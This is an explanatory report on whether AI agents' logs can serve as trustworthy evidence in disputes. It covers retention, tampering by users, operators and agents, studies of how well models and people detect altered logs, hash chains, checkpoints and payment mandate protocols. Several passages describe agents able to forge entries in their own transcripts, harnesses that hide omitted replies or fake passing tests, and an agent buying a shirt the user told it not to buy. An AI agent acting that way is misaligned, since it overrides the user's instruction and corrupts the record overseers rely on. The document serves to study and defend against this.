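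The case for keeping logs longer is strongest when an agent spends money, deletes files or does something else that is hard to reverse. A provider could keep those logs until the usual period for disputing a payment has passed, and keep the log of any run a user complains about for longer. It could delete logs of ordinary searches much sooner. The agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs was similarly selective, replacing an order that covered nearly everyone with one for logs connected to the publishers.

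The hardest decision is how long to keep the raw trace. It may contain guesses about health, finances or family matters that the user never mentioned, which is a good reason to delete it early. But it may also be the only record of why the agent bought the shirt, and a provider that expects the trace to be embarrassing can cite privacy as its reason for deleting it. A fixed retention period, announced before any dispute and with deletion paused when a user complains, would make it harder to delete traces selectively.

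## Can an outsider tell whether a log is complete and true?

Suppose the shirt buyer remembers typing "do not buy it" but obtains the full log and doesn't find those words. An adjudicator who wasn't there has to decide whether the buyer is wrong or an entry is missing.

Zhao explains that auditors of company accounts ask separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the company recorded every event. The second question is usually harder to answer from the log itself, because a missing entry may leave no visible gap.

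### Who could change a log?

Each party to a dispute may have a reason to change or withhold entries. A user might delete messages, or edit a downloaded copy, to hide having approved a purchase. The operator, the company that runs the harness, could avoid a claim by removing an instruction that the agent ignored or adding an approval that the user never gave. The company that provides the model, often the same company as the operator, may hold its own copies of what the model received and wrote, and could withhold them to hide a fault in the model. Even if nobody tampers with the log, a fault in the harness can affect any entry, because the harness writes the log.

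A shop can't normally edit an agent's log, but it can affect the log because text from its website ends up there. The shop gains if a reader mistakes that text for the user's instruction. The agent may also be able to edit the log. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can change, and that three coding tools treated a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user.

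Entries can also go missing without bad intent. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) is about software that approves or blocks each of an agent's tool calls. If the software allows a call but loses the record of its decision, the action leaves no evidence. If it records a decision but fails to deliver it, the log lists an action that may not have happened. Complete records are hardest to keep when a system is under stress, so a gap does not prove that anyone cheated.

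### Logs with only one writer

Dai and colleagues began by having a language model audit sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The model had to cite a file and line for every verdict. In all sixteen frameworks, only the harness writes the log. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. In the other three, the harness only adds entries to the log, and one of these logs includes a checksum that the harness calculates itself. A second company's model also found no framework that met the audit's standard.

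The usual protection for a log is a hash chain, which makes later changes to earlier entries detectable. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model never wrote, that the agent had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. All 28 logs passed verification because a hash chain shows only whether entries have changed since the harness wrote them.

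*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event will. In Zhao's teaching case, the firm's signed agent log passes verification but lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

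Dai and colleagues also found unintended gaps in logs. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also didn't save calls it rejected for containing an unsupported setting. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing. 19 of the logs lacked at least one call, though every log looked complete.

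A shopping agent's log could mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent asks, in one reply, to open the basket, change the delivery address and pay. The harness refuses, and the agent then asks only to open the basket. The log would leave out the refused request and show a cautious first step. It would therefore omit the attempt to pay, which is good evidence that the agent thought it could buy.

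The researchers found that 33 of the 365 unaltered logs from the study's runs would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, but nothing in a log showed whether it was one of them.

### Can a careful reader notice?

The main part of the study tested how much people and language models can learn from a log by reading it. Dai and colleagues used fourteen programming tasks. Eight recreated faults from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of bugs. Five harnesses attempted each task twice, with a seven-minute limit. Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent's model in these 140 primary runs.

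Three models then read the logs: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. They had to explain what the agent did, name the fault it was dealing with, and decide whether anyone had altered the log.

Given the logs, Claude named the fault in 91% of the runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. Given only the finished code, none of them named it in more than 17%. Five human volunteers read one log for each of the 14 tasks, and a majority named the fault in 11. Claude may have had an advantage because the agent was the same model, but it still named the fault in 83% and 88% of later runs in which the agents were other companies' models.

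The models were much worse at judging how well the evidence supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label the source of each. The researchers counted a passage as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, which was generous because it included tool outputs that the harness had filed. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, and 4–15%, depending on the model, didn't appear anywhere in the material.

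The same mistake could easily happen in a dispute over a purchase. A model's review of the shirt log might list the user's approval as confirmed when the only support is the agent's sentence "You approved this purchase." An adjudicator who uses a model to read a log should look up each quotation in the log and check who wrote it.

To test whether readers notice changes, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 logs, with one change in each. An omission removed an entry, a rewrite changed one (for example, so that a failed test appeared to have passed), and a fabrication added an entry for something that never happened. The researchers refined the changes until Claude, shown both versions side by side, couldn't pick the altered one significantly more often than chance, so the results apply only to careful alterations. Each reader saw one version at a time.

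| Reader | Omissions caught | Rewrites caught | Fabrications caught | All altered logs caught | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 39% | 66% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 46% | 80% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 79% | 93% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 35% | 25% | 46% | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered logs. Claude had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms. It rarely flagged an unaltered log, so a warning from it is meaningful evidence. Its approval is much weaker evidence. If half the logs in a set of disputes were altered and Claude performed as it did here, about 35% of the logs it passed would be altered.

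The human results come from twenty volunteers. Three of them read each copy, and the majority decided. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional investigators might do better. Larger changes weren't easier for Claude to spot. It caught between 44% and 53% of changes, whatever their size.

The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the aider logs were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest ones. So neither could tell when a reply was missing. Claude did flag all 14 logs with the invented claim about tests, but when the researchers had asked only what happened in those runs, it had quoted the claim as the agent's own report every time. Someone who uses a model to review a log should therefore ask explicitly whether the log is faithful.

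### Why omissions are hard to find

Language models also seem to have particular trouble with missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at detecting omissions and did worse when there were fewer of them. A model checking a log may therefore miss a single deleted sentence, even if the dispute depends on it.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. The study paired each correct note with a copy containing one error and measured how often a model gave the flawed copy the lower score, which guessing would do half the time. The models scored the flawed copy lower in 79–94% of cases when the error was added or changed information, but in only 50–63% when information was missing.

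Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The version that caught the most found only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6% of the correct ones. An investigator could check an operator's log the same way, but only with a second copy of the conversation, such as one the user had downloaded. The investigator would list every instruction in that copy and look for each one in the log.

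In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models whether someone had altered their reasoning traces, a kind of change that Dai and colleagues didn't test. Even when warned of this possibility, the models usually did only slightly better than guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to those of other models.

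Showing the shirt agent a trace and asking whether it is genuine would therefore be of little use. The leading commercial models might do better, but the researchers couldn't test them because their developers don't let outsiders insert reasoning.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

Since neither a hash chain nor a careful reader could reliably detect a false log, Dai and colleagues tried comparing the log with a record that the harness hadn't written. A harness has to send requests to the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed a recorder at each point. One stored every request to the model and every reply, and the other stored each program the harness started and each file that changed.

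Software then compared the log with the independent record. If a reply appeared only in the independent record, the log was incomplete, and if it appeared only in the log, someone had invented or rewritten it. Some harnesses add their own notes to a log without sending them to the model, so the check for additions needed a short list of exceptions.

On the false aider logs, the comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented claims. The strictest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. The researchers set every rule and exception before the first run, then checked one log at a time, as an auditor would. They found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions.

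The check for additions flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions reported entries missing from 15 of them, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. To test whether the check for additions was too lenient, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with records from the wrong task, and the check flagged all of them.

The later result on 84 logs is better evidence because the rules were fixed in advance and nobody could adjust them to fit it. On an earlier set of 115 altered logs, the comparison found 109 of the changes, but the check for additions wrongly flagged 37 of the unaltered originals under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. With exceptions they added after reading some of those logs, it wrongly flagged only one.

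The researchers also gave a model the rules and had it try to get false entries past the check for additions. In the first 50 attempts, the check caught every entry with newly written text but missed all 35 that reused genuine text. The researchers then repaired the check, and it caught all 50 remaining attempts.

A harness can also give the model false information and log the same information. Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported failed tests as passed, and the record of model traffic contained the false result too. The other recorder had stored the test program's result code, which revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred. For a purchase, the shop's own order record could provide a similar check.

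### Who keeps the independent record?

This method depends on an honest operator, because a company that runs the harness and also controls the independent record could change both. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched the independent record exactly and led to the same findings.

That safeguard may not be available in a real dispute. If one company runs both the agent and the model, its copy isn't independent. A provider may also never have kept copies, or may have deleted them by the time a user complains. The researchers collected theirs within a day. When they later tested the other two harnesses with the same model, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, though all of those matched.

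The recorders also have to capture every request to the model. In the 84 runs, the researchers blocked every route to the model except the one they were recording. Without such a block, a recorder can miss most requests. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 51 sessions with four coding agents over 93 days, using a gateway that logged requests to the models. The gateway recorded only 91 of the 6,775 requests because the rest went through subscriptions that bypassed it. An investigator who relied on the gateway alone might have wrongly concluded that thousands of requests in the agents' logs were fabricated.

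In a separate trace of 60 requests, the gateway recorded one model and the agent's transcript recorded another. Neither record was falsified; the gateway had sent the requests to a different model without the change appearing in the transcript. Hou and colleagues studied a single small deployment, but the example shows why investigators should look for an explanation of a mismatch before inferring fraud.

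Zhao points out that a user who wants to show that an agent broke a promise once needs much less evidence than a provider that wants to show it always keeps the promise. Suppose a provider claims that its agent never buys without approval. A user can disprove this with one verified purchase and a complete record of approvals that doesn't include it. To support the claim, the provider needs independent records that would have shown any purchase the agent made without approval.

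### How far the results apply to a user's wishes

The independent record would be most useful for checking whether the shirt agent still had the instruction not to buy, because it stores the text of every request to the model even if the harness's log doesn't. Dai and colleagues didn't test this use.

The record is much weaker evidence of what the user said, because its recorders are on the harness's side of the conversation. They can show that the harness sent the model "yes, buy it" labeled as a user message, but not that the user typed it. The check for additions therefore skips user messages, and one of the fabrications it missed in the earlier set was in a user message. To detect an invented approval, an investigator would need a record from the user's side, such as a download of the chat or a confirmation stored by the user's bank.

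The study didn't test approvals either. Three of the five harnesses are products for ordinary users, but the researchers set the answers to all their confirmation questions in advance, so no user hesitated, refused or changed their mind. The tasks were short programming jobs with a known fault, and one research team ran everything. It isn't clear whether readers would do better or worse with the log of a long shopping session, in which the disputed entry might be a single "OK".

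A second record also does little to support what the agent wrote about the user. When Dai and colleagues gave model readers the independent record along with the log, the readers named the fault about as often as they had with the log alone, or slightly less often. Most of what the readers quoted from the record was the agent's own words, and a second copy of those words proves only that the agent wrote them.

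Unlike the readers in the study, the shirt buyer knows what they typed, so they can notice that "do not buy it" is missing from the operator's log and offer a downloaded copy that includes it. But the operator can reply that the buyer edited the download, and the adjudicator will know only that one of the copies is wrong. Matching copies are much stronger evidence, because a user and an operator would rarely have a reason to make the same false change.

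## Which logging designs would withstand a hostile challenge?

The shirt buyer and the provider have different versions of the same conversation. Only one version includes "do not buy it", and each side accuses the other of editing. Computer security has methods for settling such disputes, but they work only if someone set them up before the purchase.

### From a hash chain to an outside checkpoint

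In a hash chain, each log entry stores the hash, or short identifying code, of the entry before it:

$$p_i = H(e_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $e_{i-1}$ is the whole previous entry (including its stored hash), and $p_i$ is the value stored in entry $i$. The table shows a chain for the shirt purchase, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry |
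|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: "Find a shirt under $30. Do not buy it." | 0000 |
| 2 | Agent searches the shop | 7c1e |
| 3 | Agent orders the shirt | b482 |

Suppose an employee of the provider deletes "Do not buy it" from entry 1. The hash of entry 1 changes to 19fa, which no longer matches the hash stored in entry 2. The employee can put 19fa in entry 2, but that changes the hash of entry 2, so entry 3 needs a new value too. Once entry 3 is updated, the chain is consistent again. A chain by itself therefore exposes only careless changes, or changes by someone who can't reach the later entries. It doesn't protect entry 3, because nothing follows it.

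Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed part of this problem in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In their design, a machine replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, while a trusted second machine keeps the starting key. An intruder who takes over at noon can't secretly alter the morning's entries, but can write anything from noon onwards. This seriously limits the design's usefulness for an agent's log, because the operator controls the machine from the start.

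A digital signature links a log to whoever holds the signing key. If the provider signed every chat download, the buyer couldn't edit a copy without invalidating the signature. But the provider could still sign a false log. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for agent logs and warn that nobody can detect changes made before signing. They also warn that a signer can later claim that someone stole the key, or dispute when the signing took place. In earlier slides for the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards, they had offered "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", which no signature can provide.

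An outside timestamping service can show that a log existed by a certain time. The operator sends it the log's hash, and the service returns a signed statement with the hash and the time, without seeing the conversation. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta developed this idea in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They linked each timestamp to earlier ones to stop the service from backdating. Their company, Surety, later printed hashes in the classified advertisements of The New York Times, where nobody could change them unnoticed.

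A timestamp shows only that the log existed by a certain time. If the provider timestamps its logs at midnight, an employee has until then to remove an instruction from that day's logs. The provider could also timestamp two versions of the conversation and later show the court whichever one helps its case.

Large logs raise a practical problem, because a court may need to check one entry without reading millions of others. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, remains. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$,

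$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two values. To prove that entry 1 belongs to the log, the provider supplies the entry, $h_2$ and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4, and anyone can recalculate the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so about 20 are enough for a million entries.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, describes a log built as a tree. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million took 3 kilobytes with their tree, but might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain. Their design can also prove that a later version of a log still contains everything in an earlier one. A provider could use such a tree to disclose one user's messages and prove that they belong to its log, without revealing anyone else's.

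Even with these measures, an operator can rebuild the whole log, including the chain and tree, without detection unless another party holds a recent root, called a checkpoint. If the operator rewrites its copy after handing over a checkpoint, the new root won't match it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested these layers separately on a simulated log of 10,000 events. It groups events into batches of 100 and links each batch to the one before:

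$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

$M_t$ is the Merkle root of batch $t$, and $R_t$ is the value the system publishes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in the log.

| Tampering | Caught by hash chain alone | Caught with Merkle tree added | Caught with published checkpoints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
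| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry. The first three rows are of limited use in a dispute with an operator, though, because the simulated tamperer didn't recalculate the later hashes. The tampering in the last row is closer to what a dishonest provider would do, and only the published checkpoints detected it.

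The same paper accepts that a timestamping service, or a public list that people can only add to, may be a cheaper and simpler holder than a blockchain if the parties have agreed in advance to trust it. A provider could name such a service in its terms. It could also send each new root to the buyer's phone, so that the buyer holds a copy too.

### Why a perfect seal can't reveal a missing event

All these techniques protect the integrity of the recorded entries, but they don't show that the log is complete. Zhao proves that sealing the operator's own entries more securely can't solve this problem.

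Suppose an agent may send emails only with permission. In one case, it sends emails A and B, both with permission. In another, it also sends C without permission, and the operator leaves C out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, signatures and checkpoints. Any test that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't establish whether the agent complied.

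The proof assumes that the operator may omit actions from its log but never invents them. The result would still hold without that assumption, because the log would be even less informative. The proof also assumes that outside records are accurate, which matters more in practice because a mail system or a shop can make mistakes.

Zhao's remedy is to settle what would count as proof before anyone reads the records. A claim about an agent is "auditable" if it specifies:

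- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The records contradict the claim if they establish even one violation. They support it only if there is evidence that they captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

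The firm in Zhao's teaching case says that a person approves every external email. Zhao replaces this with a narrower claim, that in March 2026 every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment met version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires prior approval through the authorisation server, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment. The auditor compares three logs, each with a different writer.

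| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 19 | Sent at 10:02:14, citing a permission | Alvarez approved this recipient and file at 10:02:11 | Delivered the same file at 10:02:15 | Met P-7 |
| No. 23 | Shows only a confirmation in the chat window | Complete, with no permission | Delivered to a press address | Violated P-7 |
| No. 31 | Cites no permission | Lost in a move to new storage | Delivered | Undecidable |
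| Unnumbered | No entry | No matching permission | Sent from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email 23 alone contradicts the claim for March. Even without it, the claim would be unsupported until someone had matched every delivery to a permission. It would be a mistake to call email 31 a violation, because its permission may have been in the lost log. Zhao suggests that the gateway record which program sends each message, to settle who sent the last email.

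Even for email 19, where all three logs match, the records establish only that someone using Alvarez's account approved this file for this recipient. Alvarez may have chosen the wrong file or clicked without reading. Zhao writes that even with every record present, "the intent" behind the confirmation for email 23 "stays out of reach". Better logging can prove which words and buttons a person used, but not what the person wanted.

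The records in this case are invented. The proof doesn't depend on testing the method with real auditors, but the method is useful only if it helps them reach better verdicts, and Zhao hasn't tested that.

### Recording the fact that matters

A log can be genuine and complete but still not be enough to settle the legal question. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can establish a finding about particular events only if it includes the legal category of those events and the relation between them that the finding depends on.

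Suppose the log entry for the shirt order reads "order placed 14:02, access permitted". The entry doesn't show what category of permission the user gave, whether to buy things or only to use the account. It also doesn't show how the permission relates to the order, including which permission applied, whether it covered the shirt, and whether it was still in force at 14:02. More entries of the same kind wouldn't supply this information.

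Janssen presents this as a minimum requirement and accepts that a record may meet it and still be false. This matters for agents because the software that assigns the category may be a language model. If the model labels the user's "OK" as "approval to buy", the label is only the model's interpretation, so the log should keep the user's exact words next to any label and show who or what applied it.

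The criterion may also be less demanding than it sounds. A judge who reads "do not buy it" just above an order doesn't need a label to see the problem, and Janssen allows a record to express the category in an equivalent form. Janssen planned an experiment to test how much the extra information helps. One panel of experts would get a plain action log, another would also see how the events were related, and a third would see the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report included no results from the experiment.

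### What current proposals record, and for whom

Recent proposals differ on whether to keep the agent's reasoning. The format by Birkholz and colleagues has a place for it, but the readable part may be empty if the provider encrypts the reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out reasoning traces because they vary between models and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because contracts may prohibit logging them.

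*Agent Flight Recorder* has a field called "intent", but it holds the tool and the details that the model proposed. In the shirt case, the recorded "intent" would be to order the shirt. None of the system's eight fields is for the user's original message. A court could see that the agent placed an order without human approval, but might not see the user's ban on buying.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a design that records prompts, reasoning, replies and tool calls in full. Both authors work for JFrog, which sells systems for storing and distributing software. The design is mainly for companies whose agents write code. When an agent finishes its work, software outside the agent's control signs a statement listing the sessions involved and the hash of each session's log. The agent's tools can't reach the stored logs or the signing key, which would prevent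 the agent from editing its own record.

But the company that runs the agent still controls both, so the design is more useful to a company checking its own agents than to a customer who suspects the company. Kainan and Hershman also acknowledge that a signature doesn't show that every session reached the recorder, and they report no results from real use.

A fourth proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part, and the user can't tell which one was at fault. In the proposed design, the user's side, the agents and the outside services each write their own records, which share an identifier. An independent auditing service signs the records and registers them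 in a public log, which can hold a hash instead of the private content.

| Proposal | Who writes the record | Who holds the signing key | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | A recording tool, possibly part of the agent's own software | Whoever signs the record | Whether the contents are true and complete |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | The operator, with checkpoints on a blockchain | The user's words, the reasoning, and actions that bypass the recorder |
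| Kainan and Hershman | Software attached to the harness, or placed between it and the model | The company, out of the agent's reach | Sessions that never reach the recorder, and changes by the company before signing |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | The user's side, the agents and the services | An independent auditing service | Services that refuse to record, and collusion between all the parties |

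Kühlewind and Birkholz's design comes closest to working for a dispute between a user and a provider, because no single party writes all the records. But the user's records come from "user-facing systems", which for most assistants means an app written by the provider. Unless those records are at least partly independent of the app, the provider could end up writing both accounts of the conversation.

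Both IETF documents are drafts by individuals. The IETF hasn't endorsed them, and neither is a standard. Kühlewind (2026) asked in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* for a session that might have led to a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined in July.

### A specification for the shirt purchase

The best design for the shirt case would combine parts of these proposals. The party best placed to observe each important event would record it, and someone with different interests would hold a copy or a hash of the record.

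| Record | What it contains | Who writes it | Who else holds a copy or hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Exact words, time, and number in the conversation | The buyer's phone, which signs it | The provider, which returns a signed receipt |
| Model's input at each step | The full text that the harness sent, including any summary that replaced earlier messages, and the model version | The harness | The model's provider |
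| Approval to buy | Item, seller, total price, delivery address, and the text on the buyer's screen | The payment service, after asking the buyer directly | The buyer |
| Tool call and result | Details of the order, the shop's reply, and the approval number | The harness | A recorder outside the harness |
| Order | Item, total, time, and approval number | The shop | The payment service |
| Reasoning | The full encrypted trace, with any summary labelled as one | The model's provider | A timestamping service, which holds only the hash |

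The provider would send a new checkpoint to the timestamping service and the buyer's phone after every user message, and again just before any payment. That leaves little time for undetected changes. The checkpoints matter most if one company runs both the agent and the model.

This design could resolve the argument over the two versions of the conversation. If the provider deleted "do not buy it", the buyer could produce the message with the provider's signed receipt. If the buyer invented the sentence after the purchase, the buyer would have no receipt for it. A false "yes, buy it" added by the provider would lack the phone's signature. Numbering the messages would expose a gap if either side withheld one.

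The approval record should also control the payment. If the payment service rejects any order that doesn't match an approval, the agent can't complete the purchase the buyer ruled out. Zhao recommends a similar check at the mail gateway. A mandate signed in advance could replace a new approval for each purchase.

If a purchase went through anyway, the model's input would show whether the agent still had the instruction when it ordered. If the agent did have it, an investigator would need the reasoning trace to look for the cause. The hash and timestamp could prove that the trace is the original, but not that it accurately reflects how the agent reached its decision.

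**Retention.** It can take about six months for a user to receive a card statement and report an error and for the card issuer to investigate, so the provider should keep the records for at least that long. Birkholz and colleagues recommended at least 12 months in the February version of their draft, which seems reasonable for messages, model inputs, approvals and orders. The reasoning trace is more intrusive, so the provider could delete it after six months unless the user has complained. Logs of searches that led to no purchase could be deleted after 30 days.

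The software can delete an entry without breaking the chain if it keeps the entry's hash. IETF slides for a companion to Birkholz and colleagues' format describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data and keeping the rest of the trace. Short messages need extra protection, because anyone could hash the word "yes" and compare the result with the stored hash. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and deleting the number along with the entry.

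Sealing a log takes little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for a typical event, so a shopping task with 200 events would need roughly a hundredth of a second and 100 kilobytes. It estimates that 1,000 checkpoints would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Ten checkpoints for one shirt would therefore cost about two cents on the first and $69 on the second, which is more than the price of the shirt. A provider could reduce this cost by combining many users' logs under one root. Storing everything the model reads would take much more space, and persuading shops and payment services to record a shared approval number would probably be the most expensive part.

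Some gaps remain. The phone's signature identifies the phone, not the person holding it. If the provider wrote the app that signs the messages, it could make the app sign something the buyer never typed, so the payment service should ask for approval through its own screen. An agent might also use a saved card to buy from a shop outside the system, and then only the card statement would reveal the order. If the provider, the payment service and the shop all colluded, the buyer would have little evidence except the records on the phone.

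Few existing systems come close to this design. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards. A provider could start more simply by emailing the user the full conversation and order details as soon as an agent buys anything. The user's email service would then hold a dated copy, made before any dispute, that neither side could easily edit.

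## Can the user's wishes be fixed in a record before the agent acts?

Companies could have the user approve a precise statement of the task before the agent starts, instead of working out afterwards what the user wanted. Luitel proposes this for the shirt case in Fortune. The agent's provider would keep the original request and turn it into limits that other companies' software can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and don't pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve this version, and the provider would sign it so that the retailer and the payment service could verify it.

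Payment companies are already building something similar, called a mandate. It is a statement of what a user allows an agent to do, digitally signed before the agent acts.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the launch and that the protocol had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, according to the protocol's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

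The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind is "closed" if it applies to a specific order, and "open" if it sets limits for an order that the agent hasn't put together yet.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout mandate | The order, signed by the shop, and its hash | The shop |
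| Open checkout mandate | Permitted shops and items | The shop |
| Closed payment mandate | Payee, amount, card or account, and the hash of the order | The credential provider, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Open payment mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method, dates, total budget and repeat payments | The same companies |

The credential provider is the company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet. Suppose the user does want the shirt and is there to approve it. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase that would go like this:

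1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. The user sees the order there and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs both mandates, which contain the same hash of the order.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for the payment.
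5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the current basket and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
6. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the user won't be there for the purchase, they approve open mandates instead. An example in the documentation is "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent must first state what it thinks the user wants it to buy, and the user must confirm. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The shop and the credential provider then check the order against the user's limits.

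The limits can be narrow. The examples in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and *Payment Mandate* allow the agent to buy one particular pair of shoes from one shop for at most $200, and the permission lasts an hour. A shop that can't evaluate a limit has to treat it as failed, and can then ask for the user to come back and approve the order in person.

In a dispute with the agent's provider, it matters whose key signs for the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. The user may hold a credential from an outside issuer, and shops trust that issuer to make sure the screen obtains consent before signing. Or the provider may run the screen and sign with its own key. This is simpler because the user needs no credential in advance, but the signature is then only the provider's claim that the user approved. A shop might reasonably rely on that claim, but it would do little to help the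 provider against a user who denies approving anything.

In a dispute, an investigator checks the records by recalculating the hashes and matching each receipt to its mandate. Under AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep the records or how an investigator would obtain them.

### Mastercard's and Visa's systems

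*Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, has up to three layers. In the first, which lasts about a year, a credential provider vouches for the user and for a key on the user's device. The device signs the second layer, which contains either a final order, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. If the user set limits, the agent adds a third layer for the actual purchase. This layer lasts about five minutes and has one part for the card network and another for the shop. The FIDO Alliance describes a biometric check of the user before the agent can complete a purchase.

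Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps a shop recognise an agent and the customer behind it. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, lists the contents of the two signed objects that an agent sends under Visa's protocol. One identifies the consumer, and the other contains the payment details or a hash of them. Neither has a field for what the consumer asked the agent to do. The protocol also has agents mark each request as browsing or paying, but the agent chooses the mark.

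| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | An order, or limits on a future order | An order, or limits on a future order | Not recorded in these two objects |
| Who signs | The user's credential or the agent's provider, and the agent if the user is absent | The credential provider, the user's device, and the agent if the user is absent | The agent |
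| What a shop can check | Whether the order fits the user's approval | Whether the order fits the user's approval | Whether a recognised agent sent this request and payment for this consumer |

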